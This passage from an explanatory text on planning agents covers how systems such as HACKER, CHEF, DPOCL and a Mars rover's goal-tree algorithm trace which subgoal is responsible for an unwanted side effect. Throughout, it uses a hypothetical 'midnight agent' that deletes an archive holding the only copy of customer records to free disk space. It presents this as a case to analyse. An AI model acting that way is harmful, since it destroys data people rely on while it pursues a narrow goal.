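Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack based a design for software agents on this theory. By default, the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan, but a separate check can let some through for consideration. This check has to take less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent could just rethink everything each time. Using less computation also makes the check fallible. Cariani suggests letting an option through when it is good enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost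 no effort. To catch side effects, an agent might similarly check whether a file it is about to delete exists anywhere else.

Many software agents follow a related design called belief-desire-intention (BDI), in which they choose plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. In the version used in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012), an agent tries another plan for a goal only if the first plan fails. This is a serious gap for our purposes, because an agent that chose to delete the archive would free the space and so never fall back on compression.

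Shapiro and colleagues want agents to revise their intentions before a plan fails. Their example is an agent with $1,700 that intends to buy a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and a printer, which costs $300 to $500. If the agent can only drop intentions, it has to give up the laptop or the printer. If it can also change how it pursues them, it can buy a Lenovo for at most $1,000 and keep both goals. Buying a laptop online for at most $800 would also work, but would replace the whole plan to go to a shop. Shapiro and colleagues prefer to keep as many top-level goals as possible and change the means as little as possible, so they favour the Lenovo. They leave open what should prompt an agent to revise its intentions, so someone would have to build in a trigger for side effects.

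### Weighing a side effect without intending it

If Hal thinks about the danger to Carla before he takes her insulin, it might seem that he intends to endanger her. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes this as a conflict between three plausible claims. The first is that a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it. The second is that a fully rational decision to act includes bringing about the side effect if the person took it into account in deciding. The third is that people intend whatever they decide to do. If the second and third claims are true, Hal intends to endanger Carla, and the first claim is false.

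The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz reject the second claim. Harman thinks including side effects in a decision wastes mental effort when we can keep track of them in our beliefs. Rozeboom replies that a decision is supposed to settle what to do, and predicting a side effect doesn't settle whether to accept it. He describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child at school as something he only expects to happen. He hasn't fully made up his mind, because he hasn't decided to leave the child there.

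Rozeboom therefore rejects the third claim, as Bratman does. Bratman explains the gap between decision and intention partly by personal policies, such as a policy against intending a certain kind of harm. Rozeboom objects that people without such a policy can also leave side effects out of their intentions. In his account, someone deliberating already has a provisional intention towards each option, which is to do it for a certain purpose if she decides on it. Hal's provisional intention is to take the insulin in order to stay alive. When he decides to take it, he accepts the danger to Carla, but his purpose is still only to stay alive.

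This seems right, and it affects how we should read an agent's trajectory. If an agent notes that some records will be lost and then deletes them anyway, we can conclude that it weighed the loss, but not that the loss belonged in its goal tree. An intention also guides later planning, so if Hal intended Carla to go without insulin, he would have a reason to stop her from buying more. Like the tactical bomber, he has no such reason if her danger is only a side effect.

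### What the questions can miss

Answering the critical questions takes knowledge that a single agent may lack. In a medical example from Atkinson and colleagues, three software agents discuss how to treat a patient at risk of blood clots. One proposes aspirin. A second knows that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause dangerous acidity. The third knows that a drug that prevents this is available. The group needed the second agent to find the side effect and the third to find a way to give aspirin safely. A BDI agent working alone is even more limited because it can choose only among the plans in its library, and its designer is supposed to have considered their side effects already.

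Questions 8 and 9 also find a side effect only if it damages a value on the list. Hal has to break into Carla's house, but the model's only values are life and freedom, and freedom depends only on money, so the break-in damages neither value. Delayed harm is also easy to miss. Carla is still alive right after Hal takes the insulin, and the original scheme considers only the state that immediately follows an action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended the scheme in *Taking the Long View* for this reason.

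The formal model can also hide alternatives. *States, goals and values* gives the example of someone who walks into a bar on a hot day wanting to quench a thirst. Lager, water or juice would all do. But in the earlier formal version, a goal was a fixed set of basic facts, so there was only one way to satisfy it. A modeller who wrote the goal as "has a pint of lager" would therefore miss water and juice as alternatives.

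Even with a complete list of side effects and alternatives, what the agent should do depends on how its values are ranked. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon take this ranking from the argument's audience. An objection defeats an argument unless the audience ranks the argument's value above the objection's. If neither Hal nor Carla has money, the objection that Carla will die defeats the argument for saving Hal unless the audience ranks his life above hers. A legislator who has to treat citizens equally can't rank either life above the other, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon would leave the choice to Hal.

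## Soggy broccoli and stacked blocks: early planners that explained their own failures

The critical questions only help if someone asks them. In the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman at MIT designed a program, HACKER, to question its own plan whenever the plan went wrong. HACKER worked in the blocks world, a simulated table with toy blocks and a hand. The hand can lift only one block at a time, can't lift a block with another on top of it, and can put a block down only where there is enough space.

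Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presents HACKER, a problem solver that improves with practice because it keeps the programs it writes and reuses them on similar problems. HACKER achieves a goal such as "get A onto B" by writing a short program, and it treats a failure as a bug in that program.

### How HACKER traced a bug

The simplest bug is a missing preparatory step. Suppose HACKER has to put block A on block B while block C is on A. Its program tries to move A and gets an error. A comment in the program lists the conditions the move requires, so HACKER checks them, finds that A isn't clear, and adds a general routine for moving everything off a block. The routine therefore also works on taller piles.

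A more interesting bug appears when all three blocks start on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER breaks this into two subgoals and begins with A on B. It protects each subgoal it achieves, so no later step may undo that subgoal until the tower is finished. To put B on C, HACKER must first clear B, so it tries to move A to the table, and the protection blocks the move.

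Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) describes how HACKER should diagnose this, although he had not yet coded that part. HACKER would start from the blocked move and work up the stack, the computer's record of which routine called which, checking at each level whether it could have done the job differently.

| Level | Could HACKER do this and leave A on B? |
|---|---|
| Build the tower | yes, if B goes on C before A goes on B |
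| Put B on C | no, because it can't lift B without clearing it |
| Clear B | no, because A is what has to come off |
| Move A to the table | no, and putting A anywhere else would be just as bad |

This is very close to the search for a responsible subgoal. It also saves HACKER from pointless attempts. Sussman remarks that PLANNER, another MIT system, would have tried making space on C before clearing B, and failed again.

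The highest "no" is at "put B on C", but HACKER doesn't replace that subgoal. Putting B on C unavoidably does harm only because HACKER put A on B first, so it reverses the order of the two subgoals in the tower program.

Sussman called this kind of bug "prerequisite clobbers brother goal", where the brothers are the two subgoals and "clobbers" means "undoes". Clearing B, a prerequisite of putting B on C, undoes A on B. The bug's name is enough to suggest the repair, which is to do the clobbering subgoal first. According to *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors* (Levitin, 1985), HACKER also creates a critic, a check that looks for the same interaction in later plans. The critic works for blocks with other names, but each new kind of error has to happen once before HACKER has a critic for it.

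Sussman's other example is a bug in a plan that succeeds. HACKER has to put A and B side by side on C. It puts A in the middle of C, where blocks are most stable, which leaves no room for B. It can't take A off C, because A's position there is protected, so it pushes A into a corner and puts B beside it. This achieves the goal, but HACKER also watches for any block that it moves twice with nothing else in between. When it sees one, it lets the plan finish and then investigates.

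The simulation records which routine made each move. HACKER finds that "put A on C" made the first move and changes that subgoal to "put A on C, packed to the side". The original subgoal was at fault because it didn't specify where on C to put A. If C had held two small towers instead of two blocks, pushing one aside might not have worked.

### The three-block problem

Swapping the subgoals is not always enough. Suppose the goal is the same tower, but C starts on top of A, with B beside them on the table. Planning researchers now call this problem the Sussman anomaly. In *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, Tate (1975) explains how HACKER approaches it. The tree shows HACKER's first attempt.

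```
Build the tower: A on B, B on C
├── Put A on B
│   ├── Clear A
│   │   └── Move C to the table
│   └── Move A onto B
└── Put B on C
    ├── Clear B
    │   └── Move A to the table   (A no longer on B)
    └── Move B onto C
```

HACKER moves C to the table and A onto B. To put B on C, it would have to take A off again, which violates the protection. So it swaps the subgoals and starts over by putting B on C, which is still sitting on A. Now it has to clear A, which means taking B off C and violating the protection on B.

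After failing with the subgoals in both orders, HACKER lets a later subgoal undo an earlier one. It moves C to the table, A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, and A onto B again. STRIPS, an earlier planner without protection, produces the same five moves without detecting that anything went wrong.

Three moves are enough to build the tower, but HACKER misses them because they interleave the two subgoals. From the starting position, getting A onto B takes two moves, C to the table and then A onto B. The single move that gets B onto C has to come between them. If it comes first, B is on top of C, so C can't move. If it comes last, A is on top of B, so B can't move.

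The successful plan therefore contains exactly the moves that the two subgoals would have needed separately. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, notes that the start and end of the plan work toward putting A on B, and the middle works toward putting B on C. Neither subgoal needs a different method. The mistake was requiring HACKER to finish one subgoal before starting the other.

In this case, the responsible subgoal by our definition depends on an arbitrary choice of which subgoal HACKER does first. If A is already on B, HACKER can't put B on C without undoing work, so the responsible subgoal is "put B on C". If HACKER starts with the other subgoal, it is "put A on B". Changing either subgoal would be the wrong repair. It is better to blame the decomposition, which includes both how HACKER broke the tower into parts and the rules it set for combining them.

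This suggests checking, before blaming a subgoal, whether the goal above it has a harmless method and whether each of that goal's subgoals also has one when the agent pursues it alone. If so, the harm probably comes from how the agent combined the subgoals. Pollock's warning about merging plans that work in isolation applies here, although the plans in the three-block problem can be merged harmlessly.

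### Was it a mistake to keep the subgoals separate?

HACKER works on subgoals one after another, on what Sussman called a linear assumption, that this will succeed unless there is evidence that the subgoals interact. The assumption failed in the three-block problem, but Tate defends it as a very powerful heuristic. The number of possible interleavings supports him, since two plans of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways, and two plans of ten steps each in 184,756. A planner that considered every interleaving from the start would waste most of its effort on subgoals that don't interact.

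Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, keeps the assumption and uses each violation to decide what to try next. It plans for A on B first, finds the violation, and swaps the subgoals. With B on C first, it finds that clearing A would undo its work, so it moves only that precondition, "clear A", in front of "put B on C". The resulting three-move plan is to clear A, put B on C, and put A on B. INTERPLAN reverses each pair of conflicting goals only once, and reversing them can't solve the problem if they conflict in both orders.

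In *Structured Planning and Debugging*, Goldstein and Miller (1976) call these mistakes rational errors because they come from reasonable rules of thumb. In their design, a planner would record its choices, including the choice to treat subgoals as independent, along with warnings about where it might have gone wrong. A debugger would then look for the faulty choice. They had not built either program, but their idea fits the three-block problem well because a choice can be sensible and still be the right one to change next time.

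Undoing a tower takes a few extra moves, since the blocks are still there. Tate also mentions swapping the values in two registers, which are memory cells that hold one value each. Copying the second value into the first register destroys the value that was there, leaving the planner nothing to copy into the second. Repeating a step can't repair that, so the planner has to save the first value somewhere else before it starts.

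### Beef, broccoli and liquid in the pan

CHEF, a program that Kristian Hammond built at Yale in the 1980s, went wrong by doing two things together, whereas HACKER had kept two subgoals too far apart. CHEF creates Szechwan recipes by altering old ones. It searches its memory for a recipe that already meets many of its goals, instead of planning for each goal separately and merging the results. *Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) compares this to a surgeon who recalls past operations instead of building each new one from primitive steps.

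CHEF created a recipe for beef with broccoli by replacing the beans in a recipe for beef with green beans. It then ran the new recipe in a simulated kitchen, stir-frying the beef and broccoli in the same pan. The beef released liquid as it cooked, which made the broccoli soggy. The goal was crisp broccoli, so CHEF explained the failure by answering a short series of questions.

| Question | Answer |
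|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The broccoli is soggy |
| What did the plan want instead? | Crisp broccoli |
| Which step should have produced it? | Stir-frying the beef and broccoli together |
| What condition spoiled that step? | Liquid in the pan |
| What caused the condition? | The beef released liquid during the same step |
| Did the liquid serve any goal? | No |

The answers determine which repairs CHEF considers. Hammond sorted failures into categories, each with its own repair strategies. The soggy broccoli belongs to the category "side effect: disabled condition: concurrent". The liquid is a side effect because nobody wanted it. The cooking depended on the pan not having too much liquid in it, and the side effect disabled that condition. The failure is concurrent because the beef released the liquid while the broccoli was cooking.

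If the cook had wanted the liquid for a sauce, the last answer would have been different, and so would the category. CHEF has a separate family of categories for failures in which a wanted effect interferes with another goal. Hammond's thesis discusses the three-block problem in that family, which fits because having A on B blocks the next move but is also part of the tower, so simply undoing it wouldn't solve the problem.

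For the soggy broccoli, CHEF could consider several repairs:

- find another way to cook the beef that doesn't release liquid
- find another way to cook the broccoli that liquid doesn't spoil
- add something that removes the liquid as it appears
- split the step and cook the beef and broccoli separately

CHEF had no stored method for removing liquid from a pan during stir-frying, so it split the step. If the liquid had come from an earlier step, removing it before adding the broccoli would also have been an option, but here the liquid appeared while the broccoli was already cooking.

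These repairs are the options that we need to find the responsible node. The goal tree is short:

```
Make a stir-fry of beef and crisp broccoli
└── Stir-fry the beef and broccoli together   (broccoli goes soggy)
```

CHEF had no way to remove the liquid, so it couldn't stir-fry the beef and broccoli together and keep the broccoli crisp. It could still make the dish by cooking them separately, so the fault was in the step that combined them, not in the goal above it. If CHEF had a way to remove the liquid, it could have kept that step, and the fault would have been in cooking without removing the liquid.

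The check from the three-block problem gives a similar answer. Broccoli stir-fried alone stays crisp, and beef stir-fried alone can release its liquid without spoiling anything, so the harm comes from combining them. But the two problems need opposite repairs, because a planner has to mix the steps of two subgoals to build the tower and separate them to make the stir-fry.

Hammond notes in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that the same technique works on plans found to be faulty before anyone runs them. A planner needs a description of how the failure comes about, and it can get one from a predicted failure as well as from an actual one.

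### What CHEF expected the next time

Hammond thought of a plan as a test of what the planner knows. If the recipe fails, some of that knowledge is wrong, and repairing only the recipe would leave the mistake in place. CHEF had made the recipe because it hadn't predicted that liquid from the beef would affect the broccoli. So it attributed the failure to both the step that cooked the two ingredients together and its prediction that the step would work.

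CHEF stored the repaired recipe under the goals the recipe meets and the problem it avoids. It also recorded which ingredients and cooking methods predict the problem. The explanation applies beyond beef and broccoli, because other meat also releases liquid when stir-fried and too much liquid makes other vegetables soggy. When CHEF later had to stir-fry chicken with snow peas, it predicted that the snow peas would go soggy and added avoiding that failure to its goals before choosing a recipe.

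A causal explanation helps CHEF avoid generalizing too narrowly or too broadly, because it shows which features of the ingredients mattered. If CHEF had stored only the fact that beef spoils broccoli, it would have ruined the snow peas. If it had generalized to all stir-fried vegetables, it would have ruled out many good recipes. After a failed strawberry soufflé, CHEF similarly marked fruit in a soufflé as a sign of trouble, and then liquid in a soufflé. The second warning also covers a soufflé with liqueur but no fruit.

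CHEF could also attach a lesson to a single ingredient. Duck contains a lot of fat, which caused trouble when CHEF used it in dumplings, so CHEF stored a reminder under "duck" to remove the fat. Because the problem came from the duck, the general method for making dumplings didn't need to change.

*Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986) contrasts this "anticipate and avoid" approach with the "create and debug" approach of existing planners. The contrast is a little too sharp for HACKER, which also kept its programs and wrote critics to catch bugs it had already seen. The clearer difference is that CHEF's memory of a failure affects which recipe it starts from, while HACKER's critics inspect a plan only after HACKER has drafted it.

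### Which part of the plan each program changed

HACKER, INTERPLAN and CHEF didn't assign responsibility in so many words, but we can tell where they located a fault from what they changed.

| Problem | What went wrong | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, all blocks on the table | A had to come off B | HACKER swapped the two subgoals |
| A and B side by side on C | HACKER moved A twice | HACKER made "put A on C" say where |
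| Tower, C starting on A | Either order undid earlier work | HACKER allowed the undoing; INTERPLAN moved "clear A" to the front |
| Beef with broccoli | Liquid made the broccoli soggy | CHEF cooked the two separately |

The fault lies in a single subgoal only in the second row. In the other rows, the programs had to change how parts of the plan fit together, and inspecting one node at a time would not reveal that fault. An investigator who uses a goal tree should therefore check each subgoal, the order of the subgoals, and the steps they share.

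The third problem also shows why it is risky to judge a trace by whether the plan eventually works. HACKER correctly found both conflicts, but it had no repair for two subgoals that conflict in either order, so it ended with the same wasteful plan as STRIPS.

### Harms that no goal mentioned

These programs could trace their failures partly because the reason for each step in the plan was available to them. HACKER, for example, adds comments to its code that explain the code's purpose. One kind of comment marks instructions that prepare for a later action, which gives a causal link. Another marks instructions written to achieve a subgoal, which gives a decomposition link. By contrast, an investigator questioning Anscombe's man at the pump has to rely on his honesty, and a language-model agent's log may not contain the agent's reasons at all.

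They also had rules for how their worlds worked. CHEF's kitchen was a simulation, so every change in it followed from a rule, including the broccoli going soggy. CHEF still created a bad recipe, because it searched the rules for the cause only after the recipe had failed. In a real kitchen, the broccoli could go soggy for a reason no rule covers, such as the cook stopping to answer the phone, and a search through the rules might then find the wrong cause or none.

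Even in the blocks world, the rules were only a partial guide to some failures. There is just one way to clear a block, but Sussman treats lack of space as a fuzzier problem. HACKER has a list of possible causes, including a cluttered or badly arranged surface. It looks for one that is present and tries the matching remedy, which may not work.

The more serious limit is that neither program would detect damage to something outside its goals. HACKER protects the subgoals it has achieved itself, and CHEF compares a finished dish with the goals it was given. If a recipe filled the kitchen with smoke but produced crisp broccoli, CHEF would count it as a success unless it had a goal about smoke.

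HACKER's definition of clutter shows how this can lead to harm. An object is clutter if there is no reason for it to be where it is, and HACKER tests for a reason by checking whether a program has protected the object's position. If HACKER needs space, it may move anything unprotected. It stops as soon as it has enough space, which limits the disturbance, but it can't detect that somebody else wants a block left alone.

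By the same definition, the midnight agent's archive is clutter. None of the agent's subgoals needed the archive to stay on the disk, so deleting it would not have violated a protection or triggered a search up the stack.

HACKER's check for double moves is a partial exception, because it finds a fault in a plan that has achieved its goal. It works because Sussman decided in advance that moving a block twice in a row was a bad sign. Somebody could likewise have told the midnight agent to stop before deleting the only copy of a file, but they would have had to anticipate the harm, or at least a sign of it.

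Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up this problem for planners in general, asking how to formally define "harm" and how an agent could avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation. A broader definition makes the second question harder because it gives the agent more to check. HACKER's checks took little computation because it looked only for damage to its own work and for blocks it had moved twice.

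## A Mars rover's goal tree: computing which effects a subgoal always brings

HACKER and CHEF found most of their mistakes by running a plan, at least in simulation. If an agent works from a library of ready-made plans, a program can find some of its side effects without running anything. The library lists every method the agent has for each subgoal, so the program can work out which effects the agent will leave behind whichever methods it picks.

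*Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, by Lavindra de Silva, Sebastian Sardina and Lin Padgham, explains how to compute which effects a subgoal always brings. Its example is a Mars rover that drives to a site, does a soil experiment and passes the results to its lander. The rover can calibrate its instruments before driving or just drive. It can radio the results or, if the lander is out of range, drive to the lander and upload them.

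```
Explore the site
├── Navigate to the site
│   ├── either: calibrate the instruments, then move
│   └── or: move
└── Do the soil experiment
    ├── Get soil results
    │   ├── Pick up soil
    │   ├── Analyse it for moisture and particle size
    │   └── Drop the soil
    └── Transmit the results
        ├── either: connect to the lander, send, disconnect
        └── or: navigate to the lander, upload
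```

### Working upwards from the steps

The algorithm gives every node two lists, one of unavoidable effects and one of possible effects. It starts with the steps and works up to the top goal, using three rules:

- All of a step's own effects are unavoidable for that step.
- A method is a sequence of parts. If an effect is unavoidable for one part, it is unavoidable for the method unless a later part might undo it, in which case it is only possible. If a later part is certain to undo it, the algorithm drops it.
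- A subgoal's unavoidable effects are the ones that all its methods share. Anything else on a method's lists is a possible effect of the subgoal.

The third rule is U(g) = U(m₁) ∩ U(m₂) ∩ … ∩ U(mₖ), where U(g) is the set of unavoidable effects of a subgoal g, and m₁ to mₖ are its methods.

Both ways of transmitting get the results to the lander, so this effect is unavoidable. Only the radio method ends by closing a connection, so a closed connection is a possible effect. Picking up soil leaves the rover holding a sample, but it always drops the sample afterwards, so "not holding a sample" replaces "holding a sample" in the lists.

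| Node | Unavoidable effects | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the site | No longer at the start; at the site | Instruments calibrated |
| Get soil results | Moisture and particle size known; no sample held | None |
| Transmit the results | Results transmitted | Connection closed; no longer at the site; at the lander; instruments calibrated |
| Explore the site | Results transmitted; moisture and particle size known; no sample held | No longer at the start; at the site; no longer at the site; at the lander; connection closed; instruments calibrated |

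The effect "no longer at the start" is unavoidable for navigating but only possible for the whole exploration. The rover has to leave its starting point to reach the site, but it may later drive to the lander. The library doesn't rule out that the rover started beside the lander, in which case it would end up where it began.

### Climbing the tree

The two lists let us trace a harm mechanically. We built the procedure below from de Silva and colleagues' definitions. Their purpose was to let a planner treat a whole subgoal as a single action.

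```
trace(harm, step):
    node = step
    while node has a parent:
        if harm is unavoidable for the parent:
            node = parent
        else:
            responsible subgoal = node
            revise the plan at the parent
            stop
    responsible subgoal = node    (the top goal)
```

The search moves up the goal tree as long as the harm is unavoidable, and stops just below the first ancestor for which the harm is only a possible effect. That ancestor is where to revise the plan, because the agent can achieve it in a way that leaves no harm behind.

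Suppose calibrating the instruments involves a flash of light that damages a nearby camera. The parent of the harmful step, "calibrate", is "navigate to the site". That parent can be achieved by a method without calibration, so the climb up the goal tree stops at "calibrate". The rover should keep navigating to sites but skip the calibration.

Now suppose that picking up soil breaks a fragile crust that took centuries to form. The rover's only way to get soil results starts with picking up soil. The experiment needs those results and the exploration needs the experiment, so the damage traces up the tree to the exploration itself. Every method of exploring will break the crust, so whoever ordered the exploration has to decide whether the results are worth the damage.

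The third harm is less straightforward. Suppose the rover was relaying signals for a weather station at its starting point, and the station is cut off while the rover is away. The "move" step causes this harm, which is unavoidable for "navigate to the site" but only possible for "explore the site". Navigating is therefore the responsible subgoal, and the plan needs revising at the top.

| Harm | Harmful step | Responsible subgoal | Where to revise |
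|---|---|---|---|
| Camera damaged | Calibrate | Calibrate | Navigate to the site |
| Crust broken | Pick up soil | Explore the site | Nowhere in the tree |
| Weather station cut off | Move | Navigate to the site | Explore the site |

Revising the exploration in the third case means changing a later step of the plan, so that the rover drives to the lander instead of using the radio. Another way to navigate wouldn't help, because every way takes the rover off its starting point. The repair can therefore be in a different branch of the goal tree from the harm.

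It also works only if the rover started beside the lander and the lander is out of radio range of the site. If the rover started anywhere else, every exploration ends at the site or at the lander, so the station stays cut off and the top goal is responsible. The lists cover every possible starting point, but an investigator usually knows where the rover started.

*Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) defines guaranteed effects both for all starting situations and for a particular one. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning builds plans by breaking tasks down with methods from a library. In the paper's example, a truck has to get to location C and may drive through other places on the way. If it starts at A, it is guaranteed not to be at A at the end. Across every state the model can describe, that effect is only possible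 rather than guaranteed, because in one of those states the truck is at A and B simultaneously, so it can drive from B to C and still be at A. The lists of effects for the actual starting situation are better for tracing harm.

### Where the climb misleads

De Silva and colleagues prove that if the algorithm labels an effect unavoidable, the rover cannot avoid it using the methods in its library. If the library leaves out a harmless method, the rover will seem to have no alternative to the harmful ones.

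The algorithm can also miss an unavoidable effect and list it as merely possible, and then the climb up the goal tree stops too low. In one of their examples, a plan for Fridays, a person travels to work, works, has drinks with colleagues and travels home. They can drive home if they have a car and are sober, or take a taxi or a bus if they have no car. After the drinks they can't drive, but the algorithm doesn't check the drinks against the conditions for driving, so it still treats driving as an available method.

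Suppose the harm is an expensive fare. Starting from the taxi ride, the climb up the goal tree stops below "travel home", because driving home costs no fare. But the Friday plan also includes having drinks, which rules out driving, so the fare is unavoidable for the plan as a whole. The two subgoals conflict, even though each has a method that avoids the fare on its own. The Sussman anomaly was a milder conflict, because the right order of moves could resolve it.

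De Silva and colleagues handle such conflicts in their own application by checking each finished plan for possible effects that might spoil a later part. If they find one, they search for a combination of methods that works and discard the plan if none exists. Before accepting an alternative, an investigator could likewise check that the agent could still have finished the rest of the plan.

A different error occurs when a sibling subgoal brings the same harm. Suppose the rover leaves tracks on protected ground on its way to the site, although it could have taken a detour. The climb stops at the step "move" and recommends the detour. But if the radio is broken and the only route to the lander crosses the same ground, the rover will leave tracks there even if it takes the detour to the site.

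By our definition, the whole exploration is responsible. The climb stops too early to find this because the harm is unavoidable for the step, only possible for navigating to the site, and unavoidable again for the top goal. It is safer to check every ancestor up to the top goal and take the highest one for which the harm is unavoidable. This requires a few more lookups in the lists, and it would also catch the Friday fare if the lists were right.

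Two harms can also be avoidable separately but not together. Olz and colleagues warn that two possible effects of a task may hold only in different outcomes. Suppose the rover can transmit its results by radio, which drowns out another rover's signals, or by driving to the lander, which crushes a sensor cable. Each harm is only a possible effect of transmitting the results, so an investigator who traces the harms separately will switch the rover from the radio to driving and back again. The investigator should instead trace the combined harm, "signals drowned out or cable crushed". Transmitting the results always causes this harm, so the trace continues up the goal tree to the experiment.

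The fourth problem comes from the rule that drops an effect when a later part is certain to undo it. The rule helps the algorithm compute the plan's final state correctly. Suppose one step turns a heater on, and a later subgoal has a method that turns the heater off and on again. If "heater off" stayed on that method's list, the algorithm would wrongly report that the heater might be off at the end of the plan.

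The lists can miss harm that a rover causes partway through a plan. The rover might block another rover's distress call while it is connected to the lander, then disconnect, so the lists show only a closed connection. Likewise, the weather station has no relay all morning, but the rover that drives back to the lander ends the day beside the station. The remedy is to add a fact that no step can undo, such as "the station has lost its relay at some point", and trace that instead. But a person has to think of the harm first and write the fact into the model.

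The lists can also include too much. Under the addendum's definition, a fact is an unavoidable effect if it holds at the end of every successful run, even if it also held at the start. If a truck sets off with a package in the back, the package is in the truck on arrival, but driving didn't put it there. Olz and colleagues therefore subtract facts that were already true. An investigator should do the same, or an agent could be blamed for records that were missing before it started.

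### Telling intended effects from side effects

The lists record what a subgoal brings about, whether or not the plan needed it. Under "navigate to the site", they don't distinguish "at the site" from "no longer at the start", although the plan needs only the first. The investigator needs the causal links to tell the two apart.

The planner that produced the Santa Fe and NAFTA examples is called DPOCL, and Young and Moore (1994), in *DPOCL*, use its links to define an intended effect. An effect of a step is intended if at least one of these conditions holds:

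- It achieves one of the plan's goals.
- It achieves one of the goals of a subplan, and the matching effect of the subgoal above is itself intended.
- It supplies something that another step needs, and that other step has an intended effect.

All other effects are side effects. The definition is recursive, so applying it means following links from step to step until they reach the plan's goals or end.

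Suppose the rover's goal is to get the results to the lander. Being at the site lets the rover pick up soil, having soil lets it do the analysis, and the analysis gives it results to transmit. These links lead from "at the site" to the goal, so that effect is intended. The same wheel movement also produces "no longer at the start", which is a side effect because no link starts from it.

The second condition depends on how DPOCL connects the levels of a goal tree. Each subplan begins and ends with a dummy step. The final step requires exactly the subgoal's intended effects, so the planner has to find a step in the subplan to supply each of them, and it records a causal link when it does. Many earlier planners for generating text recorded only which steps belonged to which subgoal. If a subgoal had two effects and its steps had six between them, the plan didn't show which of the six were needed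 for those two.

DPOCL also uses causal links to protect a plan. Whenever it adds a step, it checks whether the step might undo a fact that a link depends on. If so, it moves one of the steps or restricts which objects they can act on. Like HACKER's protection, this covers only facts the plan needs, so deleting the customer records would not have threatened any link in the midnight agent's plan.

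If "the customer records still exist" had been one of the agent's goals, the planner would have had to choose another file or another way to free space. DPOCL treats the starting situation as a dummy step too, so there would have been a causal link from the start of the night to the end of the plan. Deleting the archive at any time would have threatened that link, so moving the deletion couldn't have helped.

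A step can serve more than one subgoal, as the shared taxi ride did. DPOCL allows this because it was built to plan what a speaker should say, and one sentence often serves two purposes. In Young and Moore's example, a speaker says that Lucentio has asked for Bianca's hand, that he always considered her the fairest daughter, and that this is also why he chose her to model for his paintings. The second sentence supports the other two.

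The climbing procedure assumes that each node has one parent, so when a step serves several subgoals, the investigator has to run the procedure once for each path. Suppose the rover drives up a ridge both to collect soil and to get a clear radio signal, and damages the ridge. If it could collect soil on the plain, the soil path has a harmless alternative, but the rover would still drive up the ridge for the signal. It can avoid the harmful step only if it has another way to achieve every subgoal that relies on that step.

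When people repair a conversation, a failed step usually doesn't matter if the subgoal above it succeeds anyway. In the NAFTA example, Harry might reply that the politician is certainly pro-union, but that he didn't think her district was industrial. Young and colleagues point out that Sharon then has no need to convince him about the district, because she brought it up only to persuade him about the unions. This rule doesn't carry over to a step that does harm, because the success of the subgoal above it doesn't undo the harm. The records were still gone after the midnight agent got its 50 GB.

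### Whether the harmful step was needed at all

Following the causal links from a step to the goal also shows why the step is in the plan. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) describes this as a common kind of explanation in planning.

They warn that a causal link doesn't make a step necessary. The fact the step supplies may already have been true, or another step may also supply it. They therefore use a stricter notion, calling a step well-justified if the plan no longer works without it.

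This is worth checking before climbing the tree. Suppose the midnight agent had deleted two 50 GB archives, the first deletion had freed enough space, and only the second archive held unique records. The agent could have stopped after the first, so there would be no need to look for another way to free space. The removal test checks whether the report would still have been finished without the deletion, whereas the counterfactual test for harm checks whether the records would have survived.

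The test can make a necessary step look unnecessary when the plan contains a backup. In the example with two archives, the agent could have finished the report by deleting either one alone, so neither deletion is well-justified. But if it had deleted neither, there would have been no space for the query. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may work even if none of its steps passes the test.

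Their own contribution is to extend the test to policies, which tell an agent what to do in each situation it might reach. In their example, a daily planner meant to get someone to the office on time begins by telling them to order a dozen donuts. Each of the order's several possible outcomes provides something the policy needs later, even though the order looks pointless. They show that such a step is necessary by removing its effects from every course of events that reaches the goal and checking that none of those courses still reaches it.

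### When there is no library

Many agents know which actions are possible and what each one does, and they search for any sequence that leads to the goal instead of choosing from a fixed list of methods. Evaluating a subgoal then means checking whether any possible plan achieves it without the harm.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) study this for STRIPS-style planning problems, which describe the world as a set of facts, each true or false. An action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and the planner may leave every other fact either true or false.

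They define three kinds of side effect. A fluent side effect is any fact that the plan changes although the change wasn't part of the goal ("fluent" is a planning term for a fact that can change). A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer achieve a goal in the way it would have used, even if another way remains. Every goal side effect is therefore also a policy side effect for any agent that had a working way to reach that goal.

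The oil-leaking truck in their wildlife example shows the difference. The truck contaminates squares of the map on its way to the factory, and animals can't enter those squares. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals.

The truck can also clean up to three squares. It chooses squares that leave the beaver a way to the tree and the raccoon a way to the fountain. The raccoon has to change its planned route, so the truck has a policy side effect on the raccoon but no goal side effect. The beaver can't get to the wood, so the truck has both a policy side effect and a goal side effect on the beaver.

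To find plans with few side effects, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into one with action costs that an ordinary planner can solve. For fluent side effects, they add an action that marks the end of the real plan. The planner must then check off every fact that the goal doesn't mention, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost plan therefore changes the fewest of these facts.

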